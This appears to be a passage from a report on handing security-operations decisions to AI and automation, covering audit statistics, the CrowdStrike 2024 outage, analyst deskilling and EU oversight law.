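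The same trigger reacts slowly. If precision suddenly fell from 30% to 10%, the count over the last 100 locks would drop below 20 only after about 55 more locks, or more than two weeks. If precision fell only to 20%, the trigger would go off within a month less than half the time. The team therefore needs the hourly limit for sudden failures and the audit for slow ones.

None of these stages gives the system authority to close an alert. When it does not lock an account, the alert stays in the queue for an analyst. But the analyst may begin to assume that an alert is benign because the system didn't lock the account, especially after months of accurate locks. The system will then be closing alerts in practice, so the audit should include a random sample of alerts where it did not lock the account.

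### A good record on common alerts

A strong overall record can hide the lack of any record on the decisions that matter most. Suppose the system judges 5,000 sign-in alerts over six months and investigators later find 10 errors, which means it was right 99.8% of the time. The last column shows the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence.

| Kind of alert | Cases | Errors | Error rate could be as high as |
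|---|---|---|---|
| VPN or mobile-carrier travel | 4,700 | 5 | 0.2% |
| New device in a new country | 290 | 5 | 3.6% |
| Stolen session token | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| All | 5,000 | 10 | 0.3% |

An intruder who copies the token that keeps a user signed in doesn't need a password. The system made no mistakes on the ten cases involving copied tokens, but a system that gets one in five such cases wrong would still get all ten right about 11% of the time. The 4,700 travel alerts don't help establish its accuracy on these cases, because recognising a VPN address is a different task from recognising a copied token.

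Waiting for more cases won't solve the problem either. At 20 cases a year, the team would need 15 years to collect the 300 needed to show an error rate below 1%, and the software would change many times before then. The team can instead plant realistic token thefts and test the system on past incidents. Until it has done so, it should leave this kind of alert at the approval stage, even if travel alerts have reached sampled audit.

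Attackers make averages even less reliable, because they can choose the kind of attack. If token thefts rose from 10 to 1,000 of the next 5,000 alerts, a system that got one in five of them wrong would make about 200 errors on them instead of two, even though the software hadn't changed.

### Why old evidence loses value

A track record covers one version of a system, in one organisation, against the attackers of that period. A new model version may be better on average but worse on one kind of alert. The team can run it on stored alerts and investigate every case where its decision differs from the old version's. If the two differ on 2% of 5,000 alerts, the team has 100 cases to review. But the new version may require logs that the old one never searched and nobody stored, so it also needs a period in shadow mode on live alerts.

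People don't seem to reset their trust when a new model arrives. In Anthropic's study, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, along with better models. There is also no sign that users pulled back to wait for evidence about each new model, though turn length is too indirect a measure to settle the question.

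A new version can also change how analysts decide. The results of Malamas and Koutras suggest that analysts will approve more of its requests if it writes more assertively, even if its accuracy is the same. A team should therefore repeat its planted-request test after a wording change, even though most change procedures would treat it as cosmetic.

Some systems change without a new release. CyberAlly used analysts' feedback to refine its later output, so by the end of an exercise it differed somewhat from the system they had reviewed at the start. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that continuous retraining raises questions about who is responsible for the result, and that performance can drift. A team that allows such learning could freeze the system between reviews and treat each update as a new version.

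The organisation changes too, often without telling the SOC. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues described a flood of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a newly installed security tool. The networking team, which sat next to the SOC, didn't know about the tool either. In another case, analysts investigated heavy traffic to an outside company before discovering that their customer had just bought that company.

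With an automatic lock, the same kind of surprise would cause an outage for the people affected. If a new VPN provider adds 400 benign alerts to the usual 100, of which 30 are real, precision drops from 30% to 6%. The hourly limit slows the damage, but it is better to suspend the lock's authority before a planned change and restore it after a short return to shadow mode. That only works if whoever approves network changes tells the lock's owner in advance.

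An adapting attacker is harder to notice because the figures may improve. Once intruders learn that distant sign-ins trigger immediate locks, they can rent a server in the employee's own city. The system then locks fewer accounts, fewer employees complain, and the number of takeovers it catches might fall from 30 a month to five. That could mean attackers have given up or found a way around the rule. The team can't tell which from the lock's own statistics, so it has to compare them with evidence the system didn't produce, such as takeovers that employees report, fraud that the finance department discovers, and intrusions traced back to accounts that were never locked.

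## Repairing trust after a damaging automated decision

Moving a system back a stage, as in the account-lock plan, limits further harm. But the team still has to undo the damage, find other decisions that went wrong for the same reason and work out when to rely on the system again. CrowdStrike had to do all of this after a faulty update to its security software crashed millions of Windows computers on 19 July 2024.

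The fault lay in an update written by CrowdStrike's engineers, not in an AI's misjudgement. Software checked the update, and customers' computers loaded it automatically. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a hearing on the outage, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers testified that AI hadn't decided to release it either. The company sent out 10 to 12 such updates every day.

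### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that monitors a computer for attacks. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends it small files of patterns to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of pattern introduced in February 2024, which detects attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data.

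The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This caused no problem while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor didn't need a value for it. On 19 July, a new pattern required something specific in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, went past the end of its list and crashed. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

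| Check | Why the fault got through |
|---|---|
| 12 automated test cases | Every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | The test pattern was written to match any value |
| Four patterns released in March and April | None of them used the 21st field |
| Automatic validator in July | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the July patterns because of the March test, its trust in the validator and the earlier successful releases. The test and the releases had the same gap, since neither had ever made the sensor read a 21st value. CrowdStrike's good record on the easy case therefore didn't cover the one that mattered, much as the sign-in system had judged 4,700 travel alerts but only ten stolen tokens.

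CrowdStrike also tested the patterns less thoroughly than it tested the sensor. Meyers said the company released new sensor versions in stages but treated patterns as configuration, not code. A SOC can make the same mistake with a VPN list, an alert threshold or an agent's prompt. None of these is code, but a change to any of them can alter thousands of decisions.

### Reversed in 78 minutes

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices ran important services. Members of the House committee described grounded flights, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency calls, and cited the insurer Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

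CrowdStrike withdrew the file, which protected computers that connected later but didn't repair those that had already crashed. The sensor loads early in startup, so an affected computer could crash again before it received a correction. GeekWire reports that the initial fix was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Many disks were also encrypted. Forrester's *The CrowdStrike Moment Calls For A Redefinition Of Business Resilience* describes a week of "endlessly typing BitLocker recovery keys", the long codes that unlock an encrypted Windows disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated recovery methods on 22 July.

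CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with before the update. These figures make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include computers that never crashed. If half the sensors had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean only 94% of the crashed machines were back.

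A team should check whether the command to undo an action can still reach its target. If a system isolates a server by cutting off all its traffic, the command to reconnect it may not get through. If the system locks the account of the only administrator who can unlock accounts, no one can use the one-click undo.

In January 2023, a false alarm led Microsoft Defender to delete shortcuts that people used to open programs. Correcting the detection rule didn't bring them back. The computers still ran, so administrators could send a repair over the network, but someone had to know which shortcuts each person had. CrowdStrike's customers had the opposite problem, since they knew which file to delete but often couldn't reach the computer remotely. Before a team lets software delete anything, the team should make sure the software keeps a copy, or at least a list of what it deleted.

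### What customers could neither see nor delay

Customers could already install the newest version of the sensor on some computers and keep others one or two versions behind. But these settings didn't apply to the pattern files, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers in one session. A customer who stayed two versions behind would still have received the July file, and its computers could have crashed if that version was 7.11 or later.

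Customers had in effect let CrowdStrike decide both when to change the sensor and when to change what it looked for, but they could set limits only on changes to the sensor itself. They also had little chance to notice changes to what it looked for, since CrowdStrike promised release notes for these pattern updates only after the outage.

A SOC that buys an AI agent should ask the same question about everything the vendor can change. A contract that requires 30 days' notice of a new model may not cover a new prompt, a new data source or a new confidence threshold for closing alerts.

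### What changed, and what hadn't

CrowdStrike first fixed the immediate fault. By 27 July, it was comparing the number of fields with the number of values when it built the sensor. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and began testing every field with specific values.

The larger change was to release patterns in stages. CrowdStrike first uses each update internally. Customers can then choose to receive it early, at general release, after a further delay or not at all. Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike can't override that choice. He recommended early release for test systems and warned that customers who wait go without the newest threat information.

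In this case even the internal stage would probably have exposed the problem, because the fault crashed a computer the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. Staged release is much less likely to catch rare faults. If an update wrongly blocks a program found on one computer in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 computers has only about a 10% chance of including a computer with that program.

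Silent faults are even harder to catch. CrowdStrike says staged release can limit crashes, sudden increases in false alarms and performance problems. An update that makes the sensor overlook an attack causes none of these, so it could pass through every stage unnoticed. Similarly, a SOC could extend a new triage model from 1% of alerts to all of them without noticing that it closes more alerts about real attacks. Staged release needs seeded tests at each stage to catch such faults.

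CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that by July 2025 customers could set separate update schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, lock a computer to a particular version of the patterns and see when it last received an update. The sensor could also detect repeated crashes and put the computer into safe mode automatically, which addresses much of what slowed recovery. IT Brew (2025) reports that an analyst at the research firm Forrester had seen many customers prioritize staggered rollouts and testing before deployment. Days after the outage, the University of Alabama announced that it would send updates first to test systems, then to less critical systems and finally to the rest.

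CrowdStrike's measures did not require new ideas. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the hearing that a faulty Symantec update had crashed computers in 2007. Symantec responded by releasing updates gradually, adding automatic rollback and moving code out of the kernel. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike took measures that closely match the first two.

The third was unfinished. Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer deployment and ways for their products to do more outside the kernel, where a fault would normally crash one program instead of the whole computer. Microsoft has since started the Windows Endpoint Security Platform initiative, and CrowdStrike is taking part. But CrowdStrike said in July 2025 that kernel access "remains critical", and that it would adopt the alternatives once they worked as well. CrowdStrike has an interest in keeping its current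 design, but Meyers also made a serious argument for it, that intruders try to disable security software and a product without kernel access may not detect this.

In its annual report for the year to January 2026, CrowdStrike says it is continuing to invest in resilience, testing and customer controls but cannot guarantee that these will be effective.

### Customers who stayed

Most customers kept using CrowdStrike. The company reported gross retention of 97% for the quarter that ended in January 2025, and the same figure for the next quarter (CrowdStrike, 2025). Gross retention is roughly the share of last year's subscription revenue that a company keeps, excluding extra purchases by customers.

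The 97% retention rate is evidence of reliance, and customers can rely on a product they no longer trust. Subscriptions generally last one to three years, so many customers had no early opportunity to leave. If every contract lasted two years and they expired evenly, half would come up for renewal each year, and 97% retention overall would mean about 94% among those whose contracts were up for renewal. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is also expensive and risky, and a customer may stay because the alternatives seem no safer.

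CrowdStrike also offered customers incentives to stay after the outage, including discounts and additional products, according to the business-data site Latka. Latka also reports that the company's net retention, which includes changes in what existing customers spend, fell from 119% in January 2024 to 112% a year later. Customers could have become wary of buying more, or they could have been getting for free what they would otherwise have bought, so net retention is no better than gross retention as a measure of trust.

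CrowdStrike's annual report for the year to January 2025 lists failure to regain customers' trust as a risk, and the following year's report says that the incident "is expected to continue to harm" the company's reputation and customer relations. Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they may exaggerate. But the reports also say that some customers left or put off purchases.

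In August 2026 CrowdStrike announced its best quarter yet, with higher gross and net retention. George Kurtz, its chief executive, attributed much of the demand to companies realising that their use of AI needs security. If he is right, sales could have grown without customers regaining any trust in the update process.

The new controls could provide more direct evidence of trust. A customer that renews but keeps its most important servers on delayed updates relies on the product while limiting what CrowdStrike can do to it. If the customer reviews how earlier updates performed and then moves those servers to general release, its trust has probably grown. A SOC can track the same signs among its own analysts by recording which automated actions they turn off, delay or check by hand after a failure.

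### Responding in order

Suppose a company switches to a new VPN provider, and nobody tells the owner of the automatic account lock. As in the earlier example, only 6% of impossible-travel alerts are now real. Within an hour the system locks 20 accounts, reaches its limit and stops.

The team should first stop the action everywhere. The hourly limit has stopped the locks, but other playbooks that are still running may use the same VPN list. The team should suspend those too and save the logs before anyone starts making repairs.

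Next, the team needs to restore access to the 20 locked accounts. Unlocking them all at once can let an intruder back in, because at 6% per account there is about a 70% chance that at least one was really taken over. The team can quickly unlock the accounts of employees whose second sign-in came from the new provider's addresses and whose device is registered, then phone the others. Because of this risk, the team should write the procedure before it needs it.

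The team then has to find every decision with the same cause, which may include decisions that look nothing like the first. Here, the wrongful locks happened because the VPN list was outdated and lacked the new addresses. The list also still includes the old addresses, and if another customer of the old provider now uses them, the system may have closed alerts about real intruders as harmless VPN traffic. Nobody will report those errors to the help desk, so the team should search for every decision that used the list since the provider changed, whatever the verdict. CrowdStrike similarly checked all its other pattern types, on every platform, for the same mismatch.

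Finding other decisions with the same error is harder when a language model made them, because there may be no single faulty line of code. Sometimes the team can look for a shared circumstance instead. If it traces a missed attack to a search that returned no records, the weakness that Tsegai and colleagues found, it can reopen every alert the agent dismissed after such a search. If the team can't find a shared circumstance, it has to review a random sample of the agent's decisions and keep the agent's authority suspended until it knows how often the agent is wrong.

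The team explains the failure fourth because it can now do so accurately, though it should tell people on the first day that a failure has occurred. CrowdStrike published its preliminary review five days after the outage and the full analysis on 6 August. A useful explanation names the function that failed, so that people know which decisions to trust less. Analysts who hear only that "the AI locked out 20 people" may start to doubt its phishing verdicts, which never used the VPN list, and fail to question the closures that did.

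An explanation also gives people something to check. Meyers acknowledged the harm when he apologised to the committee on behalf of everyone at CrowdStrike, but a careless company can apologise as easily as a careful one, so an apology is weak evidence that the next update will be safe. The account of the 20 values and 21 fields is better evidence because an outside engineer can use it to judge whether the repair matches the fault. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

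Better still, the team can replay Monday's sign-ins with the corrected list and show that the system leaves the legitimate accounts alone but still locks any that were taken over. The team should also test a case that nobody used to design the repair, such as a second new provider, because the replay alone may show only that this one fault is gone.

Fifth, the team changes the limits so that an error with a different cause would do less damage. It might lower the cap from 20 locks an hour to five, and suspend automatic locking when the VPN list is more than a week old. Only adding the new provider's addresses would leave the company exposed to the next change of provider.

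Only then should the system start to regain its authority, beginning in shadow mode and with fresh evidence at each stage. A period without failures is not enough. If failures happen at random at a steady rate, the 3/n rule for audits also applies to time, so t years without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/t a year. CrowdStrike told the committee that it had gone a decade without such an incident, which was compatible with about one every three years. Even if no update caused a similar outage from July 2024 to October 2026, that period would be compatible with more than one a year. Matching the old record would take another eight years, and the outage happened despite that record. Customers who want to know sooner whether updates are safer have to look at how updates are tested and staged, and whether they can refuse them.

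## Keeping the skill and the responsibility to judge

In the VPN example, the team suspended automatic locking and worked out by hand which of the 20 accounts an intruder had taken over. That takes analysts who can investigate a sign-in without the system. If the system has handled nearly all sign-in alerts for two years, the team may have few such analysts left.

Approval, blind audits and planted tests all depend on people who can recognise a wrong verdict, a skill analysts learn by making the decisions they now hand over to the system. As the system improves, they practise less, and the cases that still reach them are the ones that were too hard for it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds that automating entry-level work may remove the way newcomers learn the job. A team could therefore lose its ability to supervise the system just as it comes to depend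 on the system. The team might not notice, because nothing tests that ability until the system fails.

### What Bainbridge saw in automated plants

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument about process industries, such as chemical manufacturing. An operator who once controlled a plant by hand now watches a computer do it and takes over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an operator who was once experienced may no longer be. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving oddly, which calls for more skill than usual.

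Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too. According to Bainbridge, people develop it only by using it and seeing the results, and they retain little of what they learn in a classroom without practice. She reported a concern that automated plants were being run by operators who had gained their skills through manual control, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Senior analysts who learned on the alert queue and now supervise AI agents are in a similar position to those former manual operators.

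People can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, and an operator told to write down readings can do so without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task" for the operator, because the company installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator can.

A SOC can avoid part of the problem because it can audit a closed alert a week later, with more time and better evidence. Bainbridge was writing about operators who had to judge the computer's decisions as it made them. Her argument applies much more directly to containment, where a delay of minutes matters.

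### Losing track of what is happening

Even an expert can fail without situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer has to act on much less information.

Suppose an agent works through 40 related alerts overnight and calls an analyst at 3:00 because it can't decide whether to isolate a database server. She doesn't know which accounts it has already locked, or that the strange traffic at 2:00 was the nightly backup. A colleague who had worked the queue since midnight would know both. If she needs 15 to 30 minutes to catch up, that takes roughly a third to two-thirds of the average 48-minute breakout time. More practice wouldn't help much, because she lacks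 facts about that night. She needs a current list of what the agent has and hasn't done, and the agent should call her before the decision becomes urgent.

### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

The best-known measurement of skill loss under AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, which they then used on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

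| | Before AI | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It's less clear that the doctors had lost skill. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it before it was introduced, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI only partly made up for a decline in the doctors. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the detection rates with and without AI would both have fallen. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so they did 1,382 examinations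 in the second period. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent on this. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Three months is also a short time for people with an average of 28 years' experience to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change in effort, which a reminder or a performance check might correct faster than retraining.

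*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that before-and-after comparisons like this one can show a decline but can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or in the cases. Other evidence on colonoscopy is more reassuring. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

The result is a warning for security teams, but we can't estimate from it how much skill analysts in a SOC would lose, if any. Both jobs involve looking for something harmful while software points out candidates. But about a quarter of the patients had an adenoma to find, whereas real attacks may make up one alert in 200 or one in 10,000. The doctors also examined every patient themselves, with or without the AI, while analysts never see the alerts that a system closes, so analysts could lose more practice than the doctors did. But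 an analyst can usually stop, search another log and ask a colleague, so she depends less on spotting something at a glance.

### What is known outside medicine

Experiments on learning partly support the objection. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports on 585 people who worked on fraction problems with or without AI. Those with AI did better until they lost access to it, then solved fewer problems than the others. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often. Both experiments show people learning less than they might have, so the findings are more relevant to junior analysts than to experts.

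*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that after getting help from an AI, people became worse at detecting fake content on their own, while their judgement of genuine content stayed about the same. The equivalent in a SOC would be analysts missing more attacks without raising more false alarms.

There is very little direct evidence from SOCs on whether automation erodes analysts' skills. A convincing study would measure analysts' unaided accuracy before and after automation, but the available evidence is mostly opinion. In ISC2's *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI, 37% said it had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36% said it hadn't. ISC2 certifies security staff, so it has an interest in the subject. The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* reports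 a prediction by the research firm Gartner that foundational skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Many teams may not have relied on AI enough for a loss to show. In SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow.

### How much routine triage teaches

Defenders of automation can reply that closing routine alerts was never good training. Suppose an analyst reads 30 alerts a shift. If 0.5% of alerts are real attacks, she meets one about every seven shifts. If 0.01% are, she meets one about every 330 shifts, or a year and a half of work, and she probably won't find out if she misses it. By Bainbridge's standard, which requires use and feedback, this is poor practice at recognising attacks.

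Working the alert queue teaches an analyst what normal activity looks like in her organisation. The university analysts knew that students used Cloudflare tunnels because they had seen so many of those alerts. Someone who never works the queue has to get that knowledge from written records or from colleagues, who may leave.

Analysts already depend on tools and outsiders. They look up suspicious addresses in reputation services, and many organisations pay another company to watch their systems. A team can't keep every skill, so it has to choose the ones it most needs. *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perishable knowledge from lasting skills. Knowledge of a particular tool's features is perishable, and an analyst who changes jobs loses it without much harm. Knowing how to approach an incident, find the data that matters and connect the evidence is useful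 with any tool. An analyst needs these lasting skills to judge an AI's verdict.

A final argument for automation is that it frees time for harder cases. One respondent told Boughton and Reid, "We spend less time grinding through tickets and more time hunting threats now." But in ISC2's survey, 35% of respondents said they had spent less time on hands-on tasks over the past year because of AI, while 32% had spent more, and 63% had spent more time reviewing AI output. Some of the freed time evidently goes into supervising the software. Managers decide whether to use the rest for harder cases or to cut staff, and 56% of respondents said AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions.

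### Practising without the system

The table compares three remedies for a team of ten analysts, three of them junior. The costs are illustrative.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence that it preserves skill |
|---|---|---|
| Each analyst works four hours a month by hand | 19 hours a month to catch up | No test in a SOC |
| Two half-day exercises a year with the system off | 70 hours a year, plus people to run them | Students found them useful, but nobody tested them later |
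| Juniors decide first on five alerts a shift | 60 hours a month, including feedback | No measurement of later skill |

If an alert takes 15 minutes by hand and eight with the system, an analyst who works by hand for four hours closes 16 alerts instead of 30. Closing the other 14 with the system takes her nearly two more hours, which is a small amount of extra work. This practice resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift.

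But at a base rate of 0.5%, the 160 alerts the team handles this way would include fewer than one real attack a month, so someone has to add known attacks and tell the analysts afterwards what they missed. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI and their unaided rate still fell, so either regular manual work doesn't prevent a loss of skill or something else caused the fall. Automatic containment of severe attacks should stay on during these hours, so that training doesn't give a real intruder an advantage.

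Exercises can contain as many attacks as the organisers like. Hahn and colleagues ran five sessions for 25 student trainees, using data from staged attacks on a small network. The trainees had no playbook or specialist tools and had to ask the researchers for each piece of data. In the first exercise, they also had to explain each request, and 7 of 16 trainees understood the full scope of the attack. One who had worked in a SOC said that earlier training had come "prepackaged", with no guesswork.

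Hahn and colleagues conclude that the trainees came to think more critically and confidently, but their study had no comparison group and no later test. Some trainees said the introductory lecture had made it obvious which attack to look for. Each session lasted three to four hours, with about as many researchers as trainees in the room, so a SOC that copied this setup exactly would double the 70 hours. Bainbridge argues that because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies, which these exercises also try to do.

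Having juniors decide first takes the most time of the three, at ten extra minutes per alert and ten minutes of a senior analyst's feedback per shift. The experiments on this method measured the quality of people's answers with AI help, and no one retested them without it. Some related evidence comes from programming. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an Anthropic study in which learners who had AI write code for them scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. The first figure is a difference and the second is a score, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a junior who asks an agent why tunnels are suspicious may learn more than one who asks for a verdict.

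With so little evidence for any remedy, a team should measure the skill itself. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes an aviation regulator that encouraged practice without measuring it. Suppose each of the ten analysts works without the system to judge 30 known attacks mixed with 30 benign alerts, once before the system is introduced and again a year later. At five minutes an alert, each round takes 50 hours of analyst time. The 300 judgments on attacks in each round would give the team roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, though a smaller fall could go unnoticed. The team would learn whether its reviewers could still do the job, but to show that automation caused a fall, it would also need a comparison group that hadn't yet received the system.

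### The approver who cannot decide

Reviewers need enough time and a practical way to refuse, as well as skill. Suppose an analyst has to approve 200 containment requests in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check takes ten minutes. She has time to check 48 properly and must answer the other 152 with almost no checking. If a refusal needs her manager's agreement and an approval needs one click, she will approve nearly all of those 152. When one of them takes a healthy payment server offline, the log will list her as the person who approved it.

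She then takes the blame for a choice her employer made when it set the workload. Blaming her also doesn't fix the cause, because the next analyst will have the same 2.4 minutes. If nobody has time to check these actions, it would be more honest to let the system take them within stated limits, make a named executive responsible for that decision, and have auditors sample the results.

Half of ISC2's respondents said their organisation ultimately holds human decision-makers accountable when an action recommended by AI turns out wrong, while 10% described accountability as ambiguous and 8% said nobody was clearly responsible. About a quarter said they often or very often had to act on AI output without fully understanding how the system had produced it, which is a problem only when they also can't check the result.

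| Who | What they should answer for | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The cases she examined, and an honest record of what she checked | Time, access to the logs, and the power to refuse without a penalty |
| SOC manager | Workload, training and whether reviews really happen | Counts of requests per shift, and authority to stop the automation |
| Executive | The decision to delegate, its limits and the remaining risk | Error rates that include misses, and a budget for audits |
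| Vendor | Accurate performance claims, notice of changes and repair of faults | A contract that spells these out, and reports of errors from customers |

In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an adviser at the security vendor Splunk argues that responsibility stays with the customer's named leaders, usually the CISO, because an AI can't answer to a board or a regulator. That is correct but incomplete, and it is a convenient position for a vendor. A contract should hold the vendor responsible for changes that the customer can't refuse, such as CrowdStrike's faulty update.

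### What EU law requires

The European Union has laws on human oversight, automated decisions and cybersecurity management. The best-known rules on oversight mostly don't apply to a SOC.

The AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 also requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An analyst with 2.4 minutes per request and no power to refuse would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

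But most SOC tools aren't high-risk. The closest entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers safety components in the operation of critical infrastructure, such as digital networks or the water supply. Under recital 55, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. An agent that triages alerts at a water company would therefore normally fall outside this entry, but one that also controlled the pumps might not.

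The recital doesn't exempt security tools from the rest of the list, which also includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A detector of stolen accounts has a different purpose, but a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats could qualify. Under Article 25, a company that starts using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The company could therefore take on duties the SOC hadn't planned for if the personnel department started using sign-in scores in appraisals.

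None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most SOCs in the EU because logs contain personal data. But its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing only if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Quarantining an email or locking an employee's account for an hour would rarely qualify, but freezing a customer's bank account for a week or dismissing someone based on a risk score might.

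Article 22 allows such decisions when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person gives explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Having a nominal approver may not keep an organisation outside the article. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A court could apply the same reasoning to a security risk score that analysts almost always follow.

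NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity, is the law most likely to affect how a SOC delegates. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, transport and health, and companies that provide managed security services. Each member state puts it into effect through its own laws, so the details vary. Article 21 requires measures for handling incidents, securing the supply chain, training staff and assessing whether the measures work. Article 23 requires organisations to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

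Article 20 of NIS2 requires the management body to approve and oversee the cybersecurity measures the organisation takes under Article 21, and its members must take training. Member states must ensure that these members can be held liable if the organisation breaks Article 21. A CISO often doesn't sit on that body, so the legal duty can fall on people senior to the one who usually gets the blame. NIS2 doesn't require a person to approve each automated action, but directors who approve automatic account locks or alert closures need enough information to oversee them, including the estimated miss rate, recent test results and the name of the person who can switch the system off.
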